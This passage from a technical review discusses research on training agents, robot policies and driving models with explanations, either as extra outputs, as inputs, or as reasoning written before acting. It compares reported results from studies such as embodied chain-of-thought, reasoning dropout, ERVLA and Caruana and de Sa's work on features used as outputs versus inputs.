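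The scoring also favours the concept explanations, because Das and colleagues scored participants with the same reward functions they used to train the agents. In Connect Four, a person who reads that blocking is a good reason for a move learns about something that earns 5 points in the test. The improvement shows that people took up the concepts, but it would be more convincing if they had also won more games, and the published scores don't show whether they did. Participants' own impressions can't answer this, since people in every condition tended to believe they had improved.

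### Explanation measures that guide training

Other researchers have used explanation methods to change how an agent trains without turning sentences into reward. *Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses numerical measures meant to help people interpret an agent to adjust its learning algorithm during training. The paper tests this on CartPole and Taxi, two simple simulated tasks, and reports significant improvements in performance.

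A member of the Airbus team behind the work describes the method in an article for the IET, a British engineering institution. As the agent trains, it computes measures such as how much events differ from its expectations and the gap in value between its best-rated and worst-rated actions, which the team calls "riskiness". These measures control how much the agent explores, meaning how often it tries actions other than the one it rates highest. Most training methods instead reduce exploration on a fixed schedule.

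In one of the algorithms, PPO, exploration depends on a term c·H that the agent is trained to increase along with reward. H is the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With two actions, H is about 0.69 when each has a probability of 50 per cent and 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10. Raising the coefficient c therefore pushes the agent to try both actions more evenly. In CartPole, c rose and fell repeatedly as riskiness changed, and the same pattern appeared in several training runs.

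Agents learned faster and more consistently with the best configurations than with the fixed schedule. But some combinations of measures didn't help, and the best combination depended on the task and the algorithm. The agent also sometimes reacted too quickly, which made results more variable. Comparing the best of many configurations with a single baseline tends to exaggerate the benefit, so a fair test would choose a configuration on one set of tasks and try it on another.

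These measures come from the learning agent itself, unlike the sentences in State2Explanation, but they aren't concept-grounded explanations. A gap between estimated values fails the first condition for a concept for the same reason "higher Q-value" does, and a person can't learn from the number why an action is risky. The results are evidence that an agent can make good use of its own uncertainty, not that it learns by explaining.

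Rewarding a model for explanations it writes itself would come closer to that claim. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to write better reflections on their wrong answers, using only feedback on whether an answer is right. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, a model's reflection on its first attempt guides a second, and training reinforces the second attempt if it succeeds. The paper reports gains over standard reinforcement learning of up to 81 per cent on complex multi-step tasks and up to 11 per cent on reasoning tasks that involve tools. In both methods, the model that writes the explanation is also the one that improves. However, neither method restricts reflections to concepts people fixed beforehand. In the second, the model also uses its reflection as input, so the gain can't be attributed to writing the reflection alone.

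## The case for reasoning before acting, in robots and driving systems

A robot policy with embodied chain-of-thought writes text before every action and uses it as input, much as a language model can use its own reflection as input to a second attempt. The argument for this design is that the policy can break a hard decision into easier ones. Robots that write this text perform better, but they can often keep much of the gain after they stop writing it.

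### How a robot comes to write before it moves

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Because it has learned from material on the internet, it can already recognise a hammer or a watermelon. Further training on robot demonstrations turns it into a vision-language-action model. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked with one called OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters. It takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs seven tokens, the units in which a language model writes. Each token stands for one number in the action, such as how far to move the gripper sideways, rounded to one of 256 values.

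Zawalski and colleagues trained this network to write an embodied chain-of-thought before the seven action tokens. The policy restates the task, lists a plan, then picks the current subtask and a movement such as "move right", briefly giving a reason for each. For example, when the robot is holding a carrot that belongs in a red bowl, the policy writes that the bowl is to the robot's right, so the robot needs to move right. The policy then gives the gripper's position in the image, and the name and bounding box (a rectangle drawn around an object) of everything it detects.

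With o for the image and instruction, r for the text and a for the action, training minimises

L = −log p(r | o) − log p(a | o, r)

The first term is the usual loss for an explanation target. In the second, the action depends on r as well as o, whereas a model that produces the explanation as an extra output predicts the action from o alone. In operation, the robot has to write r itself, so an error in the text can cause an error in the action.

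The training data cover more than 2.5 million time steps, far too many for people to annotate, so Zawalski and colleagues automated the labelling. One model described the scene and another drew the boxes. A program converted the robot's recorded motion over the next four time steps into one of 729 stock phrases. The language model Gemini 1.0 then used the instruction, the description and the phrases to write the plan, the subtasks and the reasons. The process took seven days. Because Gemini's input included the robot's motion, its reasons are plausible accounts of the demonstrations, not records of what the human operators were thinking.

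Each policy was tested in 314 trials on a real robot arm, many of them with unfamiliar objects or instructions. The policy that wrote text succeeded in 66 per cent of trials from a familiar camera angle and 64 per cent from a new one. The same network, trained on the same demonstrations without text, succeeded in 44 and 30 per cent. A version that wrote only about subtasks, with no movements or positions, succeeded in 48 per cent from both angles, so the physical details added 16 to 18 points.

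The text also lets people intervene. On three of the hardest tasks, the policy succeeded 32 per cent of the time unaided. When a person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's text to match, success rose by 48 percentage points. This resembles correcting a concept bottleneck, except that the policy still receives the image, so its actions need not follow the text.

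The main drawback is speed, because the policy writes about 350 tokens per step instead of seven. Zawalski and colleagues made it 24 per cent faster by keeping the plan and other high-level text fixed for five steps at a time, with no loss of success in a small test. Running two copies, one to update the plan and one to act, made it 40 per cent faster but doubled the computation. Chen and colleagues got only 1 to 1.2 decisions a second from such a policy, even with specialised software on a data-centre processor, while policies that wrote no text made three to four on a cheaper processor.

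### Three reasons the text might help

Chen and colleagues asked whether the robot has to write out its reasoning to get the benefit. They considered three explanations for the benefit and designed simpler forms of training to distinguish between them.

Learning to write the text may improve the policy's internal representation, since stating where the bowl is requires features for finding it. If so, learning to write the text should matter more than writing it when the policy is in use. Three training methods tested this. In reasoning pre-training, the policy first learns only to write the text and then learns only to act. In co-training, it learns both at once, but from separate examples, so the action never depends on the text. Reasoning dropout keeps the text before the action but removes a random number of the text's fields from each training example. Some examples lose all their text,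 so the policy also learns to act without any.

The text may instead serve as a curriculum. Going from "move left" to the right motor command is easy, and learning this first may make it easier for the policy to learn to go from the image to the command. To test this, Chen and colleagues used a method they call scaffolding, in which they supplied the text as context, again removing it at random, but did not train the policy to write it.

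A third possibility is that writing simply gives the network more computation, because it does another round of calculation for every token it writes. The test replaced the text with 50 to 350 meaningless filler tokens.

They ran all the variants with a 1-billion-parameter model on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. In the harder versions, objects start outside the area they occupied in training, and the hardest also include one or two irrelevant objects. The table shows success rates in per cent.

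| Training | Standard tasks | Objects moved | Objects moved, others added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 82.0 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 67.4 |
| Full reasoning, written at test time | 90.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning dropout, nothing written | 89.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| Reasoning pre-training | 87.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 | 72.8 |
| Scaffolding | 84.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| Co-training | 84.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
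| 100 filler tokens | 79.5 | 58.3 | 54.0 | 63.9 |

Pre-training raised the average by 5.4 points compared with training on actions only, while scaffolding raised it by 2.9 and co-training by 1.9. Filler tokens lowered it by 3.8 points on average across three lengths. Each policy was tested on 13,500 episodes, so the standard error of its average is about 0.4 points. That error reflects only random variation in the test episodes, and a second training run might differ by more.

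The results favour better representations as the explanation for the gains. The dropout policy gained 9 points without producing any text at test time, and it did no better when Chen and colleagues had it write the text first. Scaffolding differs from dropout only in that the policy isn't trained to produce the text, and it gained 2.9 points. About 6 of the 9 points therefore depended on training the policy to produce the text as well as read it.

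The case against extra computation is weaker. When a policy writes real text, each word records an intermediate result that the policy can use when writing later words. A filler token is the same whatever came before it, so it can't record such a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of computation aren't equivalent. The result shows that adding length alone doesn't help a small model on these tasks.

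### Why co-training gained least

Co-training is the closest match to an auxiliary output. Its gain of 1.9 points is far smaller than the gains of the odd-one-out agents. But those agents started from random parameters and mostly failed without explanations, while the robot policy started from a pretrained model and already solved 82 per cent of the standard tasks.

Chen and colleagues suspect that timing explains why pre-training gained nearly three times as much as co-training. A shortage of reasoning data doesn't explain it, since co-training spent 200,000 steps on reasoning and pre-training only 100,000. In their account, a co-trained network learns to act before its reasoning features are any good, and it settles on a poor way of getting from image to action. By the time better features exist, the two skills use largely separate parameters. The dot product of the two losses' gradients,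 g·h, would then be close to zero, and learning to explain would barely affect the actions. In pre-training, the network has to build its actions out of parameters already tuned for reasoning.

Dropout avoids the problem differently. In most training examples the text comes just before the action, so training directly encourages the network to use the text's content.

This account is a conjecture, since Chen and colleagues didn't examine the networks' parameters. They add that co-training might work better with a larger and more varied set of reasoning data, which could force the two skills to share more.

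### When the robot still has to write

Chen and colleagues found that a real robot succeeded more often when its policy reasoned before acting. They trained four policies on Bridge, a collection of real demonstrations covering thousands of tasks, and tested each in 111 trials on tasks similar to those of Zawalski and colleagues. The full-reasoning policy succeeded in 77.5 per cent of trials, the pre-training policy in 69.4, the dropout policy in 60.4 and the policy trained only on actions in 50.5.

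Their explanation is that the text in LIBERO-90 is repetitive. With only 90 tasks, the plan and the objects hardly change between attempts at the same task, so the network can absorb the information the text would provide. On Bridge, the robot meets objects and layouts it has no memorised answer for. Without writing text, it tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When the target stood on a raised platform, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time without text and 58 per cent with it. But omitting the text did no harm on tasks about left and right, which are common in the Bridge instructions. Both policies that wrote no text put a mushroom or carrot on the correct side of the other in every trial, compared with 75 per cent of trials for the policy that wrote text.

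For the Bridge test, Chen and colleagues used a dropout policy that Zawalski and colleagues had already released, which can act without text because many of its training steps happened to have no labels. The 17-point gap therefore comes from switching the writing on and off in a single network, which is good evidence that writing helps there. It is less certain that variety is the reason, because the Bridge model is also seven times larger than the LIBERO one and controls a real arm, and deliberate dropout might have prepared it better to act without text. The standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so the lead of pre-training over dropout on Bridge could be chance.

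Chen and colleagues recommend full reasoning where performance matters more than speed, dropout for narrow sets of tasks, and pre-training for varied ones. Pre-training also lets the reasoning and the actions come from different recordings.

### Which parts of the text matter

The robot's text mixes reasons with plain physical facts, and a later experiment separates them. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and other institutions, introduces a robot model called ERVLA. Before building ERVLA, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write different combinations of fields before acting. They tested it on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that require understanding language and handling unfamiliar situations.

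The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a model that writes nothing. In the first column, the model trained only on VLABench demonstrations, whose labels come from the simulator and are close to exact. In the other two, it first trained on Bridge with automatic labels. The models that wrote nothing scored 19.0 per cent without the Bridge training and 25.2 per cent with it.

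| Fields written | VLABench only | Bridge first | Bridge first, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Reason for the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path of the gripper across the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Movement and reason | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Subtask, movement and path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
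| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Only the movement and path fields helped on their own. A program derives both from what the robot did next in the recording. A typical movement label, "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", is nearly the action itself, stated less precisely. The reason for the current subtask, the field closest to an explanation, did not help on its own and added about 1 point when combined with the movement. The results have no error bars, so changes of this size are hard to interpret, but the movement clearly helped more than the reason. In this experiment, most of the benefit of "reasoning" came from having the robot outline its action before taking it.

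Writing first also requires a capable model. The researchers trained nine vision-language models with and without the full text, using dropout in the versions with text. On VLABench tasks similar to the training tasks, the text lowered the success rates of two older models, PaliGemma-2 (from 26.8 to 15.4 per cent) and Florence-2 (from 32.8 to 15.0). It raised the rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest of the nine, from 24.8 to 40.8. Part of that rise is due to Qwen3-VL-8B's oddly poor result without text, since a smaller model from the same family scored 38.2 without it and 40.0 with it.

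### When the labels are wrong

Adding object boxes lowered the model's score by 1.4 points when it trained on the simulator's labels and by 6.1 points when it trained on automatic ones. An automatic detector may place a cup at slightly different coordinates in two frames that look almost the same. The network can't predict a difference that has no visible cause, so it fits noise and trains on contradictory labels for similar scenes. The researchers call this "CoT contamination", where CoT stands for chain-of-thought.

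Dropout, which left out the text in half of the training examples, removed most of the damage. The loss from object boxes shrank from 6.1 points to 1.0, and the loss from gripper positions from 5.6 to 0.8. With dropout, the model trains on less of the bad text and practices choosing actions without it. The gain from the path field rose from 1.4 points to 3.0, while the effect of the movement field barely changed.

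The researchers also changed how they made the labels. Where they could, they calculated the gripper's position from the camera geometry instead of using a detector. They labelled object boxes only in some frames and left out any they didn't trust, reasoning that a missing label does less harm than an inconsistent one. With this process they labelled 978,743 robot recordings, about 2,600 hours in all.

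### Why more reasoning data helped one design and hurt another

A collection of this size didn't help the design that writes text and then writes the action as further tokens, though it should have if reasoning is good training material. Training first on Bridge alone raised most scores by up to about 1 point. After the researchers added three more collections, every score was lower than with no extra training, by 1.6 to 2.4 points on LIBERO and by 2.2 to 3.6 on VLABench. They used dropout throughout.

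They blame the way actions depend on the generated text. Each action token depends on everything before it, so errors in the text carry over into the actions. The text also varies in length and quality between collections. For example, if a policy writes ten facts and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, all ten will be right only about 82 per cent of the time.

ERVLA trains a robot to write out its reasoning, but in use the robot normally writes nothing. A vision-language model processes the image and the instruction, and a separate network produces smooth movements directly from the model's internal features. The vision-language model learns to write the reasoning in half of the training examples, and the loss on the movements also adjusts its parameters. An extra head, called the choice branch, proposes five candidate movements and predicts how far each is from the correct one.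 With this design, scores on both sets of tests rose steadily as the researchers added reasoning data.

The comparison only partly identifies the cause. ERVLA differs from the first design in how text reaches the action, but also in how it represents actions and in having the choice branch. The researchers also didn't test the first design with the same recordings added but without the text, so some of its decline may come from mixing very different robots rather than from the reasoning.

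Comparing ERVLA with a version trained without any reasoning text measures the text's contribution more directly. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, wording and layout of familiar tasks, the version without reasoning text succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.9 per cent for the full model. On VLABench, the figures were 40.9 and 53.2 per cent. The VLABench gain was smallest, at 5.2 points, on tasks that require common sense, where reasoning might seem most useful. On tasks similar to those in training, it was 17.1 points.

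These are large gains for a robot that writes nothing while it works, but they depend on the rest of the design. A version that kept the reasoning but dropped the choice branch scored 61.9 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, below the version with no reasoning. On real robots, the full ERVLA model succeeded in 55 per cent of trials, against 53 per cent for π0.5, a strong rival also trained on reasoning. ERVLA's lead over π0.5 was wider when instructions described an object indirectly, at 42 per cent to 31. The real-robot trials did not include the version without reasoning, so the contribution of the text there is unknown.

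### Driving systems that learn from reasons

A car has less time than a robot arm to generate text before acting. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car making one decision a second would travel about 14 metres between decisions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that language models can also invent facts about the scene. It distinguishes between language used in training, language used to plan on the road, and language that explains a decision afterwards. The best measurements in driving concern language used in training.

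The earliest of them comes from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets and paid online workers to mark which of four actions were possible: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, going left, and going right. The workers also chose reasons from a fixed list of 21, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". The labelled clips became the BDD-OIA dataset. A fixed list turns explaining into 21 yes-or-no questions, which a network can learn to answer from far fewer examples than it would need to learn to write free text.

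The network predicts actions and reasons in parallel, so this is an extra-output design rather than one that reasons first. The table shows the network's F1 scores as λ, the weight on the reasons, increases. An F1 score reaches 1 when a network finds every correct answer and adds no wrong ones.

| λ | All actions | Forward | Stop or slow | Left | Right | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.568 | – |
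| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.562 | 0.627 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.422 |

The network's choice of actions improved at every step, most for going left. Xu and colleagues argue that reasons help most where examples are scarce, because a network that learns "stop because the light is red" doesn't have to discover the link by itself. Each reason on the list belongs to a particular action, so the reasons also repeat part of the answer. The network benefited from learning to give reasons even though it still often got them wrong, scoring only 0.422. The test measured agreement with the workers' labels on still images and involved no driving.

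Those labels are also flawed. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no light is visible. The image's labels also give no reason for stopping or for not turning left. Some of these errors may arise because the workers labelled whole clips while the network sees only the last frame. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing labels, which left 7,946 training images, compared with 16,082 in the original experiment.

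Later systems get their reasons from a model instead of paid workers. In *VLM-AD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) use a vision-language model to write free-text reasons and structured action labels for recorded drives, and the driving network learns from both. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the resulting planner's path is on average 0.48 metres from the human driver's, with a collision rate of 0.23 per cent. BEV-Planner, which uses no language, has figures of 0.55 metres and 0.59 per cent. The two planners are different networks, so the gap can't be credited to the reasons. VERDI (2025), as described in *Less is More* (2025), also transfers a vision-language model's reasoning to a small driving network during training, so the car doesn't need the large model on the road.

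*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) also uses reasoning dropout, applying it at a rate of 50 per cent to a 4-billion-parameter driving model. During a refinement stage, its method samples 16 candidate pieces of reasoning for each demonstration instead of relying on a single label.

*nuReasoning* (2026) has the best-controlled comparison in driving. It trained one driving model with and without reasoning labels, keeping the network, driving data and training procedure the same, and tested both versions with written reasoning turned off. With the labels, the planning score rose from 64.98 to 73.09, and the average distance from the recorded path fell from 1.937 to 1.555 metres. Spatial labels, which describe where things are, helped the car make progress along its route, while decision labels helped it avoid collisions and stay on the road. Adding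 decision labels to spatial ones improved planning but slightly lowered the score for human-like driving, from 61.65 to 60.34.

This gain is much larger than the 1.9 points that Chen and colleagues got from co-training, even though the driving model also learned reasons and actions together and wrote nothing during the test. As in ERVLA, a separate network produces the movements while the reasoning labels train the vision-language model. That arrangement may keep the two skills more closely linked, but nobody has yet compared it with ordinary co-training on the same data.

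## Whether explanations work better as outputs or as inputs

A robot policy that learned to both read and write its reasoning gained about three times as much as one that only read it. Lampinen and colleagues compared inputs and outputs more directly with their odd-one-out agents. Some agents received the correct explanations as inputs, some learned to predict them, and some did both. Receiving explanations as inputs alone did not help, and agents that did both performed worse than those that only predicted explanations.

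### The direct test

The comparison is small, with three runs for each condition that used inputs and five for each main condition. In the caption of its graph, Lampinen and colleagues call inputs "not beneficial" but add in brackets that inputs perform "better than no explanations". They write elsewhere in the paper that inputs did not help, so the caption is probably missing a word.

This failure is surprising because the sentences contain all the information the task requires. An agent that visited all four objects and remembered the program's description of each could find the odd one out by comparing words, without using the picture.

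Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can ignore an input more easily than a target. Their agents start out knowing no words, so when a sentence is only an input, they can learn to use it only from reward. A reward of 0 doesn't show an agent that it should have compared the texture words in four sentences. When the sentence is a target, the loss trains the agent on every word, whether or not it earns a reward.

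Part of the failure may come from how Lampinen and colleagues tested the agents. They write that they evaluate without language. If they also withheld the sentences from agents that had received them as inputs during training, those agents lacked information they might have learned to use.

They left one variant for future work, in which the agent predicts a sentence and receives it as input one step later. Language models work this way, taking in each word after predicting it. After training, when no program supplies the correct sentence, the agent would have to read its own predictions. The delay would not fully prevent copying in these rooms, because the agent predicts the same reward explanation for up to 16 steps after a choice, and from the second step on it could repeat what it had just read. A fair test would have the agent predict each explanation only once.

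### How copying stops the encoder from learning

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that when an explanation is both input and target, the agent copies it to its output without learning the structure of the task. A tiny network shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose the explanation head has to give the probability p that an object is striped. The visual encoder detects stripes through a feature x that is hard to learn, and so far it gives that feature a weight w of only 0.1. For a striped object, x = 1, and

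p = sigmoid(w·x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) ≈ 0.525

The correct answer is "striped", so the loss is −log p ≈ 0.644. The gradient with respect to w is (p − 1)·x ≈ −0.475, so training increases w.

Suppose the network also receives the answer as an input z = 1, to which it has learned to give a weight of 5. The probability p becomes sigmoid(0.1 + 5) ≈ 0.994, and the gradient on w shrinks to about −0.006. The encoder learns from this example about 78 times more slowly, although it is no better at detecting stripes. The loss falls to 0.006, so a researcher who watched only the loss would think the agent had learned to explain. Without the input, p drops back to 0.525, barely better than a guess.

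In this example, the two weights would grow equally fast if they started together, since x and z are both 1. A real network can use the word immediately but has to form the texture feature across several layers, so it is likely to learn to copy the word instead of using texture. Reward still trains the encoder, but in the odd-one-out rooms, reward alone taught agents almost nothing about texture.

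Robots that reason in text before acting avoid this problem, even though the text is both a training target and an input. The policy predicts each word before it receives that word as input, and it has the full text as input only when it predicts the action.

A sentence that never changes can also teach the encoder nothing, because the network can produce it without using its input. This may be why Nasir and colleagues' agents did badly when they predicted only the goal and the current subgoal. If each agent trained on a single puzzle, as the design suggests, the goal line was the same at every step. Nasir and colleagues never gave the text to the policy as an input, so their comparison can't show whether that would have worked better.

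### When the agent can't work out the explanation

Explanations work better as inputs when they contain something the agent could not have worked out. In the last trial of the wand task, for example, three objects are each unique in a different feature, and a hidden feature determines which one earns the reward. An agent that reaches this trial without having run any experiments can only guess, so it succeeds a third of the time, whereas an agent that can read "the dimension is shape" could succeed every time.

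The same sentence would teach this agent nothing if it were used as a target. If the hidden feature is equally likely to be colour, shape or texture whatever the room looks like, the best the explanation head can do is give each word a probability of 1/3. The loss stays at log 3 ≈ 1.10. The gradient on the score for "shape" is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 in the third of episodes where shape is correct, and 1/3 in the others. These average to zero, so the encoder gets no consistent push in any direction.

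In the actual wand task, the agent can experiment first, so the hidden feature follows from its observations and the same sentence becomes a good target. Whether an explanation works better as an output or an input therefore depends on its wording, on what the agent has seen by the time it has to predict the explanation, and on whether someone can keep supplying it after training.

### Features that help more as outputs

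Researchers had to choose between using information as an output or an input in ordinary prediction tasks long before they trained agents on explanations. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell trained networks to rank pneumonia patients by risk. Hospital records contain lab test results, but a doctor has to judge a new patient's risk before ordering the tests, so the networks could be trained to predict the results but couldn't use them as inputs for new patients. Predicting the results, combined with a new method of learning to rank patients, improved accuracy by 10 to 50 per cent. Because this figure covers both methods, we can't tell from it how much predicting the results helped.

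The alternative was to predict the test results first and use those predictions as inputs. Caruana and de Sa report in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* that this worked less well, and they then built artificial tasks to find out why.

In one task, a network receives two numbers, A and B, each coded as ten binary digits, and has to output sigmoid(A + B). A second feature, sigmoid(A − B), can be added as either an input or an output. For random numbers, A − B is uncorrelated with A + B, so on its own the feature is almost useless for predicting the answer. Adding it as an input barely changed the average error, from 0.0648 to 0.0647. Adding it as an extra output lowered the error to 0.0631. To predict A − B, the network has to decode the digits of A and B, which it also has to do to predict A + B.

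The gain is only 2.6 per cent, but explanation targets work by the same mechanism. The targets "only striped" and A − B can help without containing the right action, as long as predicting them requires features that the main task also needs.

Caruana and de Sa then used noisy copies of A and B as the extra features. With little noise, the copies worked better as inputs, because the network could use them instead of decoding the digits. With more noise, they worked better as outputs. Beyond a certain noise level, using the copies as inputs made the network perform worse than it did with no extra features, but using them as outputs never did.

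The researchers attribute the harm to the network's reliance on the noisy inputs, which "explain away" some of the training signal and leave less of it to teach decoding. This is a weaker form of the copying problem. The noisy values did less damage as targets because early in training the network learned a smooth function that ignored much of the noise.

*Using Feature Selection to Find Inputs that Work Better as Extra Outputs*, also by Caruana and de Sa, reports the effect in real data on DNA. The task was to recognise boundaries between stretches of DNA that cells use to build proteins and stretches that they ignore. A network that used the 30 best features as inputs was right 94.16 per cent of the time. Adding the next 30 features as inputs lowered this to 93.66 per cent, while adding them as outputs raised it to 94.32 per cent. The improvement over leaving them out was about one case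 in a test set of 667, although it was consistent across random splits of the data. The difference between using them as outputs and using them as inputs was larger, at 0.66 percentage points.

In *Benefitting from the Variables that Variable Selection Discards*, Caruana and de Sa (2003) extended the work to three artificial and two real problems, and reported "somewhat better" performance on the real ones. Explanations from hurried annotators or automatic labelling are noisy features too, so these results favour using them as outputs, but don't show that the gains will be large.

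Caruana and de Sa also tried using a feature as both input and output while blocking the direct path between the two. They call their early results promising. The odd-one-out agents that had explanations as both inputs and targets had no such block.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

If conditions change, even an accurate explanation can mislead an agent that has come to depend on it. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three tasks, using extra information that was cheap to collect. The first task was to identify types of land cover from satellite measurements, with climate data as the extra information. The second was to recognise cropland in satellite images, with location and readings from vegetation-related wavelengths as the extra information. The third was to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, with seven attributes, such as a beard or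 makeup, as the extra information.

The networks learned each task from labelled examples from familiar conditions. The networks that used the extra information as an output first learned to predict it, using examples from both familiar and new conditions, and then learned the main task. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task and conditions | Not used | As input | As output |
|---|---|---|---|
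| Land cover, outside Africa (familiar) | 75.9 | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| Land cover, Africa (new) | 58.3 | 54.8 | 61.0 |
| Cropland, three US states (familiar) | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Cropland, two other states (new) | 90.3 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Faces without hats (familiar) | 90.5 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Faces with hats (new) | 72.6 | 77.4 | 77.7 |

In both satellite tasks, using the extra information as an input improved accuracy in familiar places but reduced it in new ones, while using it as an output improved accuracy in new places. With the photographs, both uses improved accuracy on familiar and new kinds of image, and outputs did at least as well as inputs. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because attributes such as beards are equally informative with or without a hat.

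In the cropland task, coordinates helped the network fill in gaps between places it had seen, but did not help in Indiana or Kentucky, where it had no labelled examples. With only the vegetation readings as inputs, accuracy in those states was 1.5 points higher than with no extra information. Inputs can therefore help in new conditions if their relation to the answer stays the same.

Xie and colleagues explain the trade-off with a model in which everything is linear:

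w = Bx

y = θ_w·w + θ_u·u + noise

z = Aw + Cu

Here x is the ordinary input, y is the answer and z is the extra information. The vector w contains a few features computed from x, and u stands for influences that can't be determined from x. Since z depends on u, a network given both x and z can recover u. Xie and colleagues prove that if u affects y, then with enough examples such a network predicts y better than one that ignores z, in conditions like those seen in training.

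New conditions can reverse this. Suppose u has no effect on y, but the network gives u a weight of 0.1 in its prediction because of chance patterns in the training data. If u has a standard deviation of 1 in training, this mistake adds 0.1² × 1² = 0.01 to the average squared error. If u has a standard deviation of 10 in the new conditions, the mistake adds 1, while a network that ignores z avoids it entirely.

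A network that predicts z from x can discover w, which is all that x reveals about z, though it can't recover u. It then has to learn the answer from only a few features instead of all of x. If x has 100 numbers and w has 10, the avoidable error from limited data falls to a tenth in conditions like those in training. Under the main theorem, a network that uses z as an output does at least as well, on average over training sets, as one that ignores z, no matter how the distributions of x and u change.

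The theorem assumes linear networks, squared error and features w that z and y share. It also assumes that z has at least as many dimensions as w and as u, and that x and u are independent. It requires at least as many labelled examples as the combined dimensions of x and u, plus unlimited unlabelled examples that include z, from both familiar and new conditions. The theorem compares using z as an output with ignoring z, so it doesn't prove that outputs always work better than inputs.

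The need for data from new conditions is the hardest to meet with explanations. In a smaller version of the land-cover experiment, networks that learned to predict climate only in familiar places scored 57.7 per cent in Africa, no better than networks that ignored climate. Those that learned from both familiar and new places scored 59.8 per cent. An agent that explains only its training rooms is like the networks limited to familiar places. It would need explanations for the new rooms too, though not rewards, to get the benefit predicted by the theorem.

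Xie and colleagues also combine the two uses. A network that takes z as input labels many familiar examples. A second network, which has learned to predict z but never takes it as input, then trains on those labels along with the original ones. On land cover, the second network scored 77.4 per cent in familiar places and 61.5 per cent in Africa, better than either use alone. Similarly, one agent could read explanations as it acts, and a second agent could learn to imitate it without reading them.

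### Language as a bottleneck or an extra output

Two studies of how language helps a network learn a rule from a few examples appear to contradict each other. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) found that a description worked better as a bottleneck than as an extra output. Mu and colleagues later found the reverse. Both studies used a task in which a network sees four images that share a concept, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and decides whether another image fits it.

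In the bottleneck design, one part of the model learns from described examples to judge whether an image fits a description. A second part learns to propose descriptions. For a new task without a description, the model proposes several, keeps the one that best fits the four examples, and uses it to judge the fifth image. The first part receives no other information about the four examples when it judges the fifth image.

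The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are from Andreas and colleagues, whose second task was to infer a word-editing rule from five examples. The other two are from Mu and colleagues, whose second task was to tell apart unfamiliar bird species after seeing one photograph of each.

| Task | No language | Extra output | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes (2017) | 64 | 64 | 70 |
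| Word editing (2017) | 62 | 59 | 76 |
| Shapes (2019) | 60.6 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Birds (2019) | 58.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 |

Mu and colleagues attribute the disagreement on shapes to the models' architecture. The extra-output model of 2017 had one encoder for the example images and another for the image it had to judge, and only the first was trained to predict descriptions. The second overfitted, learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. With a single encoder for all the images, the extra output helped. The 2017 result therefore shows only that an extra output can't help layers it doesn't train.

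In the 2019 results on shapes, the difference between the two designs is within the margin of error. On birds, the bottleneck did worse than using no language, probably because Mu and colleagues gave the models only 20 descriptions per species. The bottleneck has to produce a usable sentence for every new task, and some of its sentences got the bird's colour wrong. The extra-output design doesn't need a sentence when the model is used, so such mistakes can't affect it. Mu and colleagues conclude that any benefit of the bottleneck probably comes from learning to predict language, which both designs do.

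That conclusion is too strong for word editing, which they didn't test and where the bottleneck had its largest advantage. Andreas and colleagues varied the number of descriptions the model could try on that task. With one description, it scored 66 per cent on their validation tasks, the same as the model without language, and with 100 it scored 80 per cent. The gain came from having many candidate rules to check against the examples, since putting a single rule into words brought none. A model that produces its sentence only as an extra output can't search this way.

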